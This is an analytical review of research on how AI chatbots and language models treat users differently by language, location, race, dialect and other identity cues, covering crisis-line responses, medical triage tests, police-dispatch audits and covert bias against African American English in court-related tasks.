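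These differences are not evidence of bias by age or gender, because the six simulated users also differ in their problems, their way of talking and the details of their plans, and there is only one user of each kind. The simulated users also respond to the chatbot, so a bad early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but the study does not report checking the judge's labels against human ones.

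The two minors fared about the same as the adults. General chatbots averaged 5.1 harmful behaviors per conversation with the minors and 5.2 with the adults, and companion chatbots averaged 13.9 and 15.6. This fits the near-equal scores in DistressBench, but the small difference for companion chatbots is hardly reassuring.

When the crisis had progressed to the point that the user had a suicide plan, the share of conversations with at least five harmful behaviors fell from 23% to 10% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok. Part of this may be due to how the conversations were judged, since harm could be easier to spot when the user is more explicit.

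### Language

DistressBench is in English and its criteria for resources are based on US crisis services, so its scores don't show how well chatbots respond to users who write in another language or live in another country. The Singapore test included some Singlish, the local variety of English, and its fictional people come from a multilingual setting, but it did not compare languages. No published test appears to send chatbots the same suicidal messages in several languages and compare the replies. This is a major omission, and such a test would be fairly easy to run.

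The closest evidence comes from models that classify text instead of answering a person. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B equivalent material in English and Chinese. Both models expressed more stigma about mental illness in Chinese, and the language also affected how they classified content. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) found that a model rated the same scenario's urgency differently depending on the prompt's language, while human raters were mostly consistent. If a chatbot judged urgency this way, a person could get a crisis line in one language and general advice in another. But a wrong label does not always lead to a worse reply, because a chatbot might offer a crisis line at either level of urgency.

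For many languages, basic research is missing. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) presents what its researchers believe is the first system for classifying suicide risk in helpline calls in Levantine Arabic. Studies of real users can also cover a narrow group of people. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a mental health chatbot, every participant lived in the United States, spoke English and had a job and health insurance. Younger and less educated participants were more likely to screen positive for suicide risk, and the researchers note that the rate may be higher among people without jobs.

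Writing in English does not solve the problem for everyone. In interviews from 2024, some people described using chatbots in English even though they could express distress better in another language. In *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (Teng, 2026), seven female domestic workers in Singapore talked to a chatbot about the stress of caring for elderly people. Four communicated well in short or ungrammatical English, and some were surprised at how much the chatbot understood. Three found detailed English messages hard to write at first and were more comfortable in their own language, and one had trouble with words in the replies.

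This is encouraging, but the women were under only mild strain and the study did not test suicidal messages. Misreading a complaint about work does little harm because the user can explain again, but a person in crisis may not try twice. Their limited English may also make a warning sign vaguer, and models handle indirect signals badly.

### Crisis lines outside the United States

A crisis line helps only if the user can reach it, and the US number 988 is useless to someone in London. Robert Hart, a reporter for The Verge, tested this from London in December 2025 by telling chatbots about thoughts of self-harm and asking for a crisis line. Hart, in *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, reports these first responses:

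| First response | Chatbots |
|---|---|
| UK crisis lines | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| US crisis lines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a question about location | Character.AI, Claude, DeepSeek |
| US crisis lines, from apps for therapy or mental health support | Earkick, Therachat, Ash |
| Refusal | Meta AI, Grok (which also named an international organization) |
| No reaction to the disclosure | Replika |

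This test involved one reporter and one prompt, and some of the products have changed since. Meta called its refusal a technical glitch, and its chatbot gave local resources when Hart tried again. Ash later added a pop-up with the right UK services. But a larger study found the same problem. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland sent increasingly serious suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them meant for mental health support. The university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes giving the correct emergency number as the chatbots' biggest problem. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country, according to Scienceline (2026).

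Chatbots sometimes give the wrong crisis line number even when they have the information to give the right one. Claude offered US lines even though it could correctly identify Hart's location when asked. Chatbots without access to the location could have asked for it, and those that first gave US numbers provided suitable local ones once they had Hart's UK location. Experts told Hart that chatbots should ask where a user is before giving any number, because a person in acute distress may give up after trying one that does not work.

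In Liao and colleagues' examples, one general chatbot gave a user local crisis resources, while Grok gave the 13-year-old girl two US crisis lines that were not local to her. The study did not measure whether the crisis lines in its test were local.

A user's language is a poor guide to which country they are in. A Spanish speaker in Texas needs a US crisis line that answers in Spanish, and an Indonesian domestic worker in Singapore needs a Singapore service, preferably with someone who speaks Indonesian. A proper test would therefore vary language and country separately, and check that each number the chatbot gives works and that whoever answers can understand the caller.

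## Medical advice and emergency triage

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York ran two large tests of AI medical advice, both concerning triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The results seem to conflict on whether a patient's identity affects the advice. In 2025, nine LLMs made different recommendations for the same emergency cases depending on the patient's race, income, housing or sexuality. In 2026, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, under-triaged about half of the emergencies in a test, meaning it judged them less urgent than they were, but its advice did not differ significantly by race or sex.

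### The same patient with 32 backgrounds

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 emergency department cases. Each case had 24 versions, one with no personal details and 23 that placed the patient in a particular group. The models decided how urgent the case was, what further tests to run, how to treat the patient and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, used 1,000 cases and 32 backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

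The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and were more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients. In the first version, the differences were largest for mental health assessments, and every model, whatever its size, showed significant bias.

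The symptoms were the same in every version, so medical need could not explain most of these differences. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* notes that the differences did not match what real doctors would recommend. The best-known figure is that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ patients, but sources disagree about the baseline. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* compares these patients with other groups, while TechTarget compares the recommendations with what was clinically indicated. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the base rate, because a rise from 1% to 7% of patients and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but the second affects ten times as many people.

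Unnecessary care can harm patients. Procedures carry risks, and a doctor who sees a recommendation for a mental health assessment may be quicker to attribute chest pain to anxiety. Some adjustment for housing may be reasonable, since a homeless patient has no home to recover in, but neither sexuality nor income should determine who gets a psychiatric assessment or which scan a patient needs. Instructions to avoid bias helped only partly, reducing it in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF.

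### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. The company says it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but that it can help users decide how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 vignettes (short written cases), starting two days after the launch. The vignettes covered 30 medical scenarios, each with and without findings such as lab results and vital signs.

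Every vignette had 16 versions, which combined two races (Black or white), two sexes, the presence or absence of a barrier to care (such as poor insurance), and the presence or absence of a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. This gave 960 replies. Three doctors had set the correct level of urgency for each vignette. They agreed on a single level for 30 clear vignettes and accepted either of two neighboring levels for 30 "edge" vignettes. The results for the clear ones were:

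| Correct advice | Vignettes | Correct replies (%) | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2 | Too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0 | – |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9 | – |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4 | Not urgent enough |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 replies about emergencies (52%). The 64 replies covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma reply, the tool identified an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

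When a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. The tool sent all 128 of those patients to the emergency department. Combining them with the original emergencies lowers the error rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

### What the null result can rule out

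Among the clear cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +14 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no gap, a modest gap in favor of Black patients, or the tool under-triaging an extra 14 out of every 100 Black patients. Results for sex and barriers to care were also inconclusive.

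The interval is wide because each group had only 16 to 19 under-triaged replies. If the true gap were the measured 2.7 points, a simple comparison would need roughly 2,800 independent replies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study's replies were also far from independent, because the 16 versions of each vignette are nearly identical. In the study's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objects that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations do not affect its answers.

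In one vignette where the tool's triage did vary, ketoacidosis with lab results, the tool under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. This is weak evidence that race affected triage, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 28% of the time if race made no difference, and because Ramaswamy and colleagues chose this vignette as an illustration.

The researchers told the reviewers that the interval reflected "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity". They were less careful in the published paper, where they credited ChatGPT Health with "resistance to sociodemographic biases" and suggested that it may have safeguards that general models lack. It may have such safeguards, but a null result with an interval this wide cannot show that it does.

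The edge cases provide somewhat better evidence of equality. Misleading remarks raised the share of replies with a changed recommendation from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3%. The patients in the 240 cases without such remarks still varied in race, sex and barriers to care. If the researchers measured changes from the version with a white man and no barriers, as their design implies, those three factors together changed at most eight recommendations. A large racial effect on how urgently ChatGPT Health treats borderline cases therefore seems unlikely, at least for these 30 vignettes.

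These findings contradict Omar and colleagues less than they first appear to. Omar and colleagues found the largest effects in mental health assessments, which the ChatGPT Health study did not measure, and some of the groups most affected were unhoused or LGBTQIA+ patients, whom that study did not include.

### The dispute over the format

Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to answer each prompt with one of four letters, use only the information provided, and ask no clarifying questions. Reviewers objected that patients do not ask for or get advice this way. The researchers replied that a fixed format made scoring reliable, and that real users would probably get worse results because they leave out symptoms.

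Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* by giving the same 60 vignettes to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original prompts and also rewrote the cases in a patient's words, asking for either a letter or an ordinary written reply. Two LLM judges assigned each written reply to one of the four levels. The table shows how many of 12 replies recommended the emergency department, with both counts where the judges disagreed.

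| Emergency | Original prompt, letter | Patient's words, written reply | Patient's words, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Surprisingly, the more natural format had the highest error rate. But every written reply counted as under-triage still advised same-day care, which the judges assigned to the 24–48 hour level. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the replies typically told patients to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The judges scored only the main recommendation, so this counted as an error. A doctor on the team reviewed two of these replies and considered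 their advice safe. The doctor also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department.

The retest makes 52% hard to defend as a general failure rate, but it cannot rule out that rate for ChatGPT Health, which the researchers could not access. They withdrew an earlier claim that natural wording fixes the problem, and acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The retest adds no evidence about equality because it used only the versions with a white man and no barriers to care. Conditional advice could itself create a gap, since it works best for people who own a glucose meter and can interpret the reading.

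Error rates also vary in other tests. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covered questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors overstated the urgency, and with ordinary prompts the models caught both emergencies every time. Users cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to identify its mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of the emergencies they under-triaged.

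### The suicide banner

ChatGPT Health can also show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared inconsistently for a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal lab results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

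They then tested five more scenarios, for a total of 14 vignettes and 224 replies. Only four vignettes ever triggered the banner: one of the six in which the patient had a method in mind, and three of the other eight. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes one of the researchers describing the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk".

There is strong evidence that the banner was unreliable but only weak evidence that it was inverted, because there were too few vignettes to distinguish one in six from three in eight. The researchers also recorded only the banner, whereas DistressBench and similar tests score the reply's text, so a reply without a banner could still have recommended urgent help.

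Race and sex made no difference in the ten vignettes that never triggered the banner, or in the two about pills. The treatment was equal but poor, since neither a Black woman nor a white man who mentioned pills and normal lab results saw the banner.

### Psychiatric treatment and the wording of advice

In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), Bouguettaya and colleagues looked at what models recommend once a patient is in psychiatric care. They wrote ten cases covering five diagnoses. Each case had three versions, one that left out the patient's race, one that implied the patient was African American, and one that stated it. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a small medical model, each proposed a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the versions and rated the 120 replies for bias.

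*Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias* found that the models it tested often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race. Their diagnoses showed little bias, with most scoring 1.5 or below on the raters' scale from 0 to 3. NewMes-15 was the most biased model and Gemini the least.

The study gives reason to investigate further, but it does not reliably measure the gap. With ten cases, three versions of each and four models, the 120 replies amount to one reply per model to each version, so the raters could not tell random variation from an effect of race. The study also had no versions with white patients, so some of the differences may be reactions to any mention of race. The raters judged bias by comparing the versions, so they may have known which patients were African American, and this could have influenced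 their scores.

*Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) measured the wording of medical advice, not its content. Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model, answered 500 medical questions for each of 84 patient profiles, which combined four age groups, three sexes (including intersex) and seven ethnic groups. Replies to intersex patients and Indigenous patients were the hardest to read. On the Flesch reading ease scale, where higher is easier and plain English scores about 60 to 70, replies averaged −3.5 for intersex patients, 4.8 for women and 5.9 for men. Mental health advice was especially hard to read, averaging −8.7 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

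By these scores, no group got readable advice. Replies to men were at a school grade level of 22.5, which is beyond a doctorate, and replies to intersex patients were at 24.6. Scores this high suggest that the formula did not work properly on this text, perhaps because it counted each bulleted list as one long sentence. Longer lists would then make a reply look harder to read. Group names may also have affected the scores, as job titles may have in the street vendor study, because "American Indian or Alaska Native" has far more syllables than "White". Kondrup and Imouza did not check whether the advice was correct, so the longer replies could have been more thorough or just wordier. The largest difference between ethnic groups in how urgent the advice sounded was only 0.004.

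### Police dispatch in English and Mandarin

An audit of AI models handling emergency calls to the police suggests that identity is more likely to matter in some cases than in others. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models read call transcripts and assign one of five priority levels, from no police response (1) to an immediate specialized response (5). They wrote 15 pairs of transcripts that differed in a single detail. In some pairs, only one version gave a person Islamic dress or a Muslim name, or described a suspect as a Black man. In the rest, a person was a woman in one version and a man in the other. Each model judged every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 decisions.

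Six of the pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. The average absolute gap between versions was 0.015 levels for these six and 0.207 for the other nine, which included loitering, an abandoned bag and a stranger following someone home. All 34 gaps of half a level or more, counting each model and language separately, came from those nine.

The direction of the gap depended on the situation. In the table, a positive number means that the detail raised the priority:

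| Call | Detail | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a backpack in a subway station | Muslim | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| Man with a backpack stands near a monument | Muslim | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Black | +0.12 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Stranger follows the caller home | Stranger is Black | −0.22 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Stranger follows the caller home | Caller is a woman, not a man | +0.27 | +0.37 |

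A few models account for much of the monument result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by 1.7 levels in English and two levels in Mandarin, possibly because its training overcorrected for a stereotype. Lower priority harms a caller who needs help, though it may protect an innocent man from an encounter with armed police. Gaps by gender were about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and gaps by race were about half as large, so an audit in only one language would have underestimated one of these gaps.

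The contrast between clear and ambiguous calls is large, but Guey and colleagues describe it after dividing the calls by how much bias they produced, which makes their significance test less meaningful. One of the nine high-bias calls was about a woman asking for directions, which is clearly not an emergency. The audit therefore shows that gaps vanished when violence was under way, but not that they vanish whenever the right answer is clear. The calls about Black suspects also had no version with some other description, such as a tall man, so part of that effect could come from the caller being able to describe the suspect at all.

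### Whether ambiguity reconciles the results

A reason to expect larger gaps in ambiguous cases is that a slight bias changes a model's answer more often when the model is about equally likely to choose either option. Suppose an identity cue pushes a model slightly toward the more urgent answer, raising its chance of choosing that answer from 50% to 62%. If the chance were already 98%, the same push would raise it only to 98.8%. On this account, the bias is also present in clear cases but rarely changes the decision.

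The best medical evidence of unequal performance is *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026). It tested 12 models on 100 emergency department cases of dizziness, which can be a symptom of anything from an inner ear problem to a stroke. Each case had a neutral version and 33 versions that described the patient, and the models gave just over two million answers in total. Their answers differed most between groups when the diagnosis was ambiguous, and differed less when the case contained clearer information.

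Several other results are consistent with disparities being larger when the right answer is less clear. Omar and colleagues found the largest gaps in decisions about whether to order a mental health assessment, which are often a matter of judgment. Bouguettaya and colleagues found little bias in diagnosis, which a well-written case largely settles, and more in treatment, where several plans may be acceptable. Kearney and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the models were uncertain, and found that medical answers varied with a user's earlier writing.

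The ChatGPT Health study is a harder test because half its vignettes were borderline, and race still had no significant effect. But those vignettes may have been ambiguous only to people, since ChatGPT Health rarely changed its answers to them unless the message contained a misleading remark. For a proper test, researchers would need to measure the model's uncertainty by asking the same question many times, and then check whether identity has the largest effect where its answers vary.

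Ambiguity cannot explain all the disparities. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on science questions fell by about 25 percentage points when the user seemed foreign and poorly educated, although the questions had clear answers that it otherwise almost always got right. Ambiguity also doesn't predict which group will be worse off. Kondrup and Imouza note that the models Omar and colleagues tested recommended mental health assessments more often for Black transgender women, while Tessler and colleagues found that models recommended them 12.2 percentage points less often for this group than for patients with no description. The effect of income also reversed, with models recommending brain imaging 4 percentage points more often for low-income patients in the dizziness study. Differences in models and symptoms may explain the reversals, but a correction designed for the bias in one study could worsen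 the bias in the other.

If ambiguity does contribute to the gaps, giving models clearer information should reduce them, as Tessler and colleagues suggest. A hospital can require its staff to enter vital signs and test results, but someone asking a chatbot at home may have neither. In the ChatGPT Health study, adding such findings reduced the share of replies recommending unnecessary doctor's visits for minor conditions from 95% to 34%, but did not reduce under-triage of emergencies. People without a regular doctor are less likely to have recent test results, so they would more often get an unnecessary referral, which they may also be less able to afford.

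## Defendants who speak African American English

The police-dispatch audit used prompts that identified a suspect as Black. A court file may not mention a defendant's race, but the defendant's way of speaking can signal it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether dialect alone changes how models judge people. It compared African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, with Standardized American English (SAE).

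### Judging a speaker by a tweet

The method comes from sociolinguistics, where researchers play people recordings in two dialects and ask them to rate the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues instead used the text of 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into SAE. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation began "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, they put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and measured the probability the model assigned to various next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

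A word's score is the average, over all pairs, of the log of the ratio between its two probabilities:

q(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ log [P(x | AAE tweetᵢ) / P(x | SAE tweetᵢ)]

A positive score means the model associates the word more with AAE. If the AAE version always made "lazy" twice as probable, the score would be log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers also ran the test on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. These tweets differ in subject as well as dialect, so the comparison is more realistic but less controlled.

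They tested 12 versions of five models, all of them now old. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 resemble modern chatbots.

### Two hypothetical trials

In the first trial, the researchers told the model that someone was accused of an unspecified crime, gave it a tweet as the person's statement, and compared "acquitted" with "convicted" as the next word. In the second, they told the model that the person had committed first-degree murder and compared "life" with "death". They chose these outcomes because racial disparities in them are well documented. Black people make up about 12% of US adults but 33% of prisoners and over 41% of people on death row.

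| Model | Convicted, AAE (%) | Convicted, SAE (%) | Death, AAE (%) | Death, SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 | 60.9 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| All models | 68.7 | 62.1 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

Every gap except T5's is statistically significant. The overall conviction gap of 6.6 percentage points mostly reflects the oldest models, which had more versions in the test. The gap was 18 points for GPT-3.5 and 14.5 for GPT-4.

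GPT-4's 10.5% is the share of AAE tweets that made it more likely to choose death, not the share of defendants it would sentence to death. Because a model may favor one word regardless of the tweet, the researchers divided each word's probability by its probability with no tweet. Suppose a model gives "death" 10% and "life" 90% without a tweet, and 12% and 88% with one. The study counts this as a death sentence because "death" has become a fifth more probable, even though "life" remains far more likely. The gap between dialects is still evidence of bias.

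The combined figures also mix the effects of dialect and subject matter. The gap in death sentences was 3.0 points when the tweets had the same meaning and 8.5 points when they were unrelated. The gap in convictions was 8.5 points for matched tweets and 2.7 for unrelated ones. Even the matched tweets don't always have the same meaning. "I'm finna go to sleep" means that the writer is about to go to sleep, but the translation has "finally going to sleep". Another translation changes more than the grammar by replacing a form of a racial slur with "guy".

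There is good evidence that the models respond to AAE itself, not just to unusual English. When Hofmann and colleagues added random errors to the SAE tweets, the garbled tweets evoked racial stereotypes only about half as strongly as AAE did, although they were much harder for the models to process. Appalachian English also evoked the stereotypes about half as strongly as AAE, and Indian English had no significant effect. However, the researchers ran these checks only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

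### Overt and covert bias

The models gave very different answers when the prompt mentioned race than when it used text in AAE. The five adjectives that GPT-4 most associated with Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in AAE, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues call the associations with race overt and those with dialect covert.

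They compared both with a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives to describe ethnic groups. The models' covert associations were closest to the answers from 1933 and even more negative. The results are not directly comparable, though, because the people judged a named group while the models judged the writers of tweets. People also react badly to the dialect. In an earlier experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi sounded more criminal and less trustworthy in AAE than in SAE.

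Larger models understood AAE better and showed less overt bias but more covert bias, though the evidence on size is uneven. On the study's scale, covert bias rose from 0.005 in the smallest version of T5 to 0.113 in the largest, but only from 0.087 to 0.089 between the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2. GPT-3.5 had a high score of 0.187, but it was both the only very large model in this comparison and the only one trained on human feedback, so either its size or that training could explain the score.

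In that kind of training, people rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The researchers tested its effect by comparing GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which had no such training. Overt associations were much more positive in GPT-3.5, but the increase in covert bias (from 0.153 to 0.187) was not statistically significant. Human feedback therefore widened the gap between overt and covert bias by improving the overt answers. A developer who asks a model about Black people and gets a flattering answer may wrongly think the problem is solved.

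*Aligning to What?* (2025), a later study of human feedback that used the same kind of test, found negative rather than flattering overt associations with African Americans in every model it tested.

### What this means for real trials

The experiment shows that AAE pushes models toward harsher outcomes when they have no other information to consider. Hofmann and colleagues deliberately left out the evidence a real trial would have, to isolate the effect of dialect, but this also let a small bias affect the outcome as much as possible, as in the ambiguous police calls. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, the strength of the facts affected a model's decisions much more than the writing style did. Strong evidence might shrink the dialect gap in the same way, or it might leave the gap intact if the case depends on whether to believe the defendant. Nobody seems to have tested this.

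The statements were also ordinary tweets about things like exams and bad dreams rather than testimony. The researchers measured probabilities instead of asking the models for a verdict, partly because some models would have answered only after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training.

No court is known to let a language model choose a defendant's sentence, so the 4.9-point gap in death sentences does not estimate how many more people will be executed. The findings matter more for routine tasks in which a model reads a party's own words and nobody thinks of the result as a judgment.

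### Whether the bias persists in newer models

The covert associations persist in models newer than GPT-4. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts, with one text in each pair in AAE and the other in SAE. All 19 were less likely to call the AAE version professional, by 77 percentage points on average, or its writer educated, by 69 points. Some of this may come from reading the question literally, since many people would call "ain't" informal whoever wrote it. A literal reading explains less well why AAE writers also scored 18 points lower on average for intelligence and about 30 points lower for seeming hireable.

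By contrast, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically White ones. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to spot. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) also changed only the names in 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no significant effect in any of their 36 planned comparisons. A court that tested its software with names alone could easily conclude that it was fair, even if it was biased against African American English.

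Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three models on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. The bias was larger when a model rated both versions together, which is worrying for disputes in which a court weighs one person's account against another's. It was also larger when the prompt named the dialects. The apparent conflict with Hofmann and colleagues may arise because they named a race rather than a dialect, and models may have learned to avoid bias only when race is mentioned. Further training to give both versions equal scores reduced the bias for some traits, but did not work consistently for side-by-side ratings.

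Race is probably not the only cause, since low prestige seems to count against a speaker even when race is not involved. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on judgments about tenants, neighbors and roommates. All ten associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than SAE. But when judging tenants, they favored Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, over SAE. They did not do so in the more personal roles of neighbor and roommate. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, so they may not reflect how Nigerians write. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that GPT-5 Mini almost perfectly associated dialect with being uneducated.

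None of these studies repeated the two trials or tested the leading models of late 2026. The negative associations persist in models released up to 2025, but it is unknown whether they still lead to more convictions or death sentences.

### Juries, sentences and bail

Other experiments come closer to a courtroom but do not test dialect. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models playing jurors with different backgrounds and ideologies. The simulated jurors were harsher toward defendants whose backgrounds were opposite to their own. This may show only that models can portray biased people, not that they are biased when asked to be neutral.

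*LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that the sentences Qwen2.5 72B predicted differed by about one to seven months depending on details that should not matter. For example, they were 1.8 months shorter when the defense lawyer was non-binary instead of male. The study tested many such details, so some of the smaller effects could be due to chance.

*Judging by Appearances?* (2025) tested how well models that can read images make bail decisions. All but one were right less than half the time, and they denied bail to a large majority of the people who should have received it, whether Black or White, male or female. They expressed high confidence in about 68% of these wrongful denials. A court that checked these models only for a racial gap could miss their high error rate across all groups.

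### How judges use generative AI

Judges use AI mainly for research and paperwork. The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a survey of US federal judges in late 2025. More than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and the most common use was legal research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). The researchers chose 502 judges at random and 112 replied, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). With so few replies, the 60% figure could be off by about nine points either way, and by more if judges who like AI were more likely to reply.

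Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes judges who go further and use AI to draft jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. One judge in the article used it during a hearing to research a point that had come up. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* covers a report by the National Center for State Courts on judges who adopted AI early. These judges found it most useful for administrative work, but some also used it to summarize long filings or draft written work.

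Policies on AI vary among judges. In the federal survey, one in three judges allowed AI in their chambers and one in four had no official policy. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey banned AI for research and drafting after blaming a flawed opinion on an intern's use of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). In interim guidance from July 2025, the Administrative Office of the US Courts cautioned judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales says AI may be suitable for summarizing but advises against using it for legal research, the most common use among the American judges surveyed.

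### Where dialect could affect a party

Dialect can affect any step in which a model processes what a party said or wrote, so banning AI from deciding cases does not remove the risk. Some courts, for example, use software to transcribe hearings or translate documents.

| Task | Does the model process a party's own words? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research, jury instructions | Rarely | Little that depends on dialect |
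| Summarizing filings or testimony | Yes | Changed meaning, lost detail or a less favorable tone |
| Drafting a procedural history | Sometimes | The same errors, in the court's own document |
| Preparing questions for a hearing | Often | More skeptical questions for one side |
| Transcribing speech | Yes | Wrong words in the official record |
| Translating | Yes | Wrong meaning, especially for dialects with little training text |

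No study seems to have measured these possible effects in a working court. One possible error involves the AAE sentence "she be drinking", which means that she usually drinks. A summary that changes this to "she is drinking" would replace a habit with a single occasion, which could matter a great deal in a custody case. The title of *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes this kind of risk, since a judge who sees only the corrected version has no reason to check it. The summaries of street vendors' comments suggest that a model can also omit content because of the identity it infers for the speaker.

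Transcription errors are particularly serious because they affect every later use of the record, including appeals and summaries written by a model. Human transcribers can be unreliable too. Abdullah and Orji cite a 2019 study in which official court transcribers got AAE testimony wrong often enough to distort the record. It is therefore fair to judge transcription software by whether it does better than human transcribers. Keeping the audio would let a party challenge a transcript made by either.

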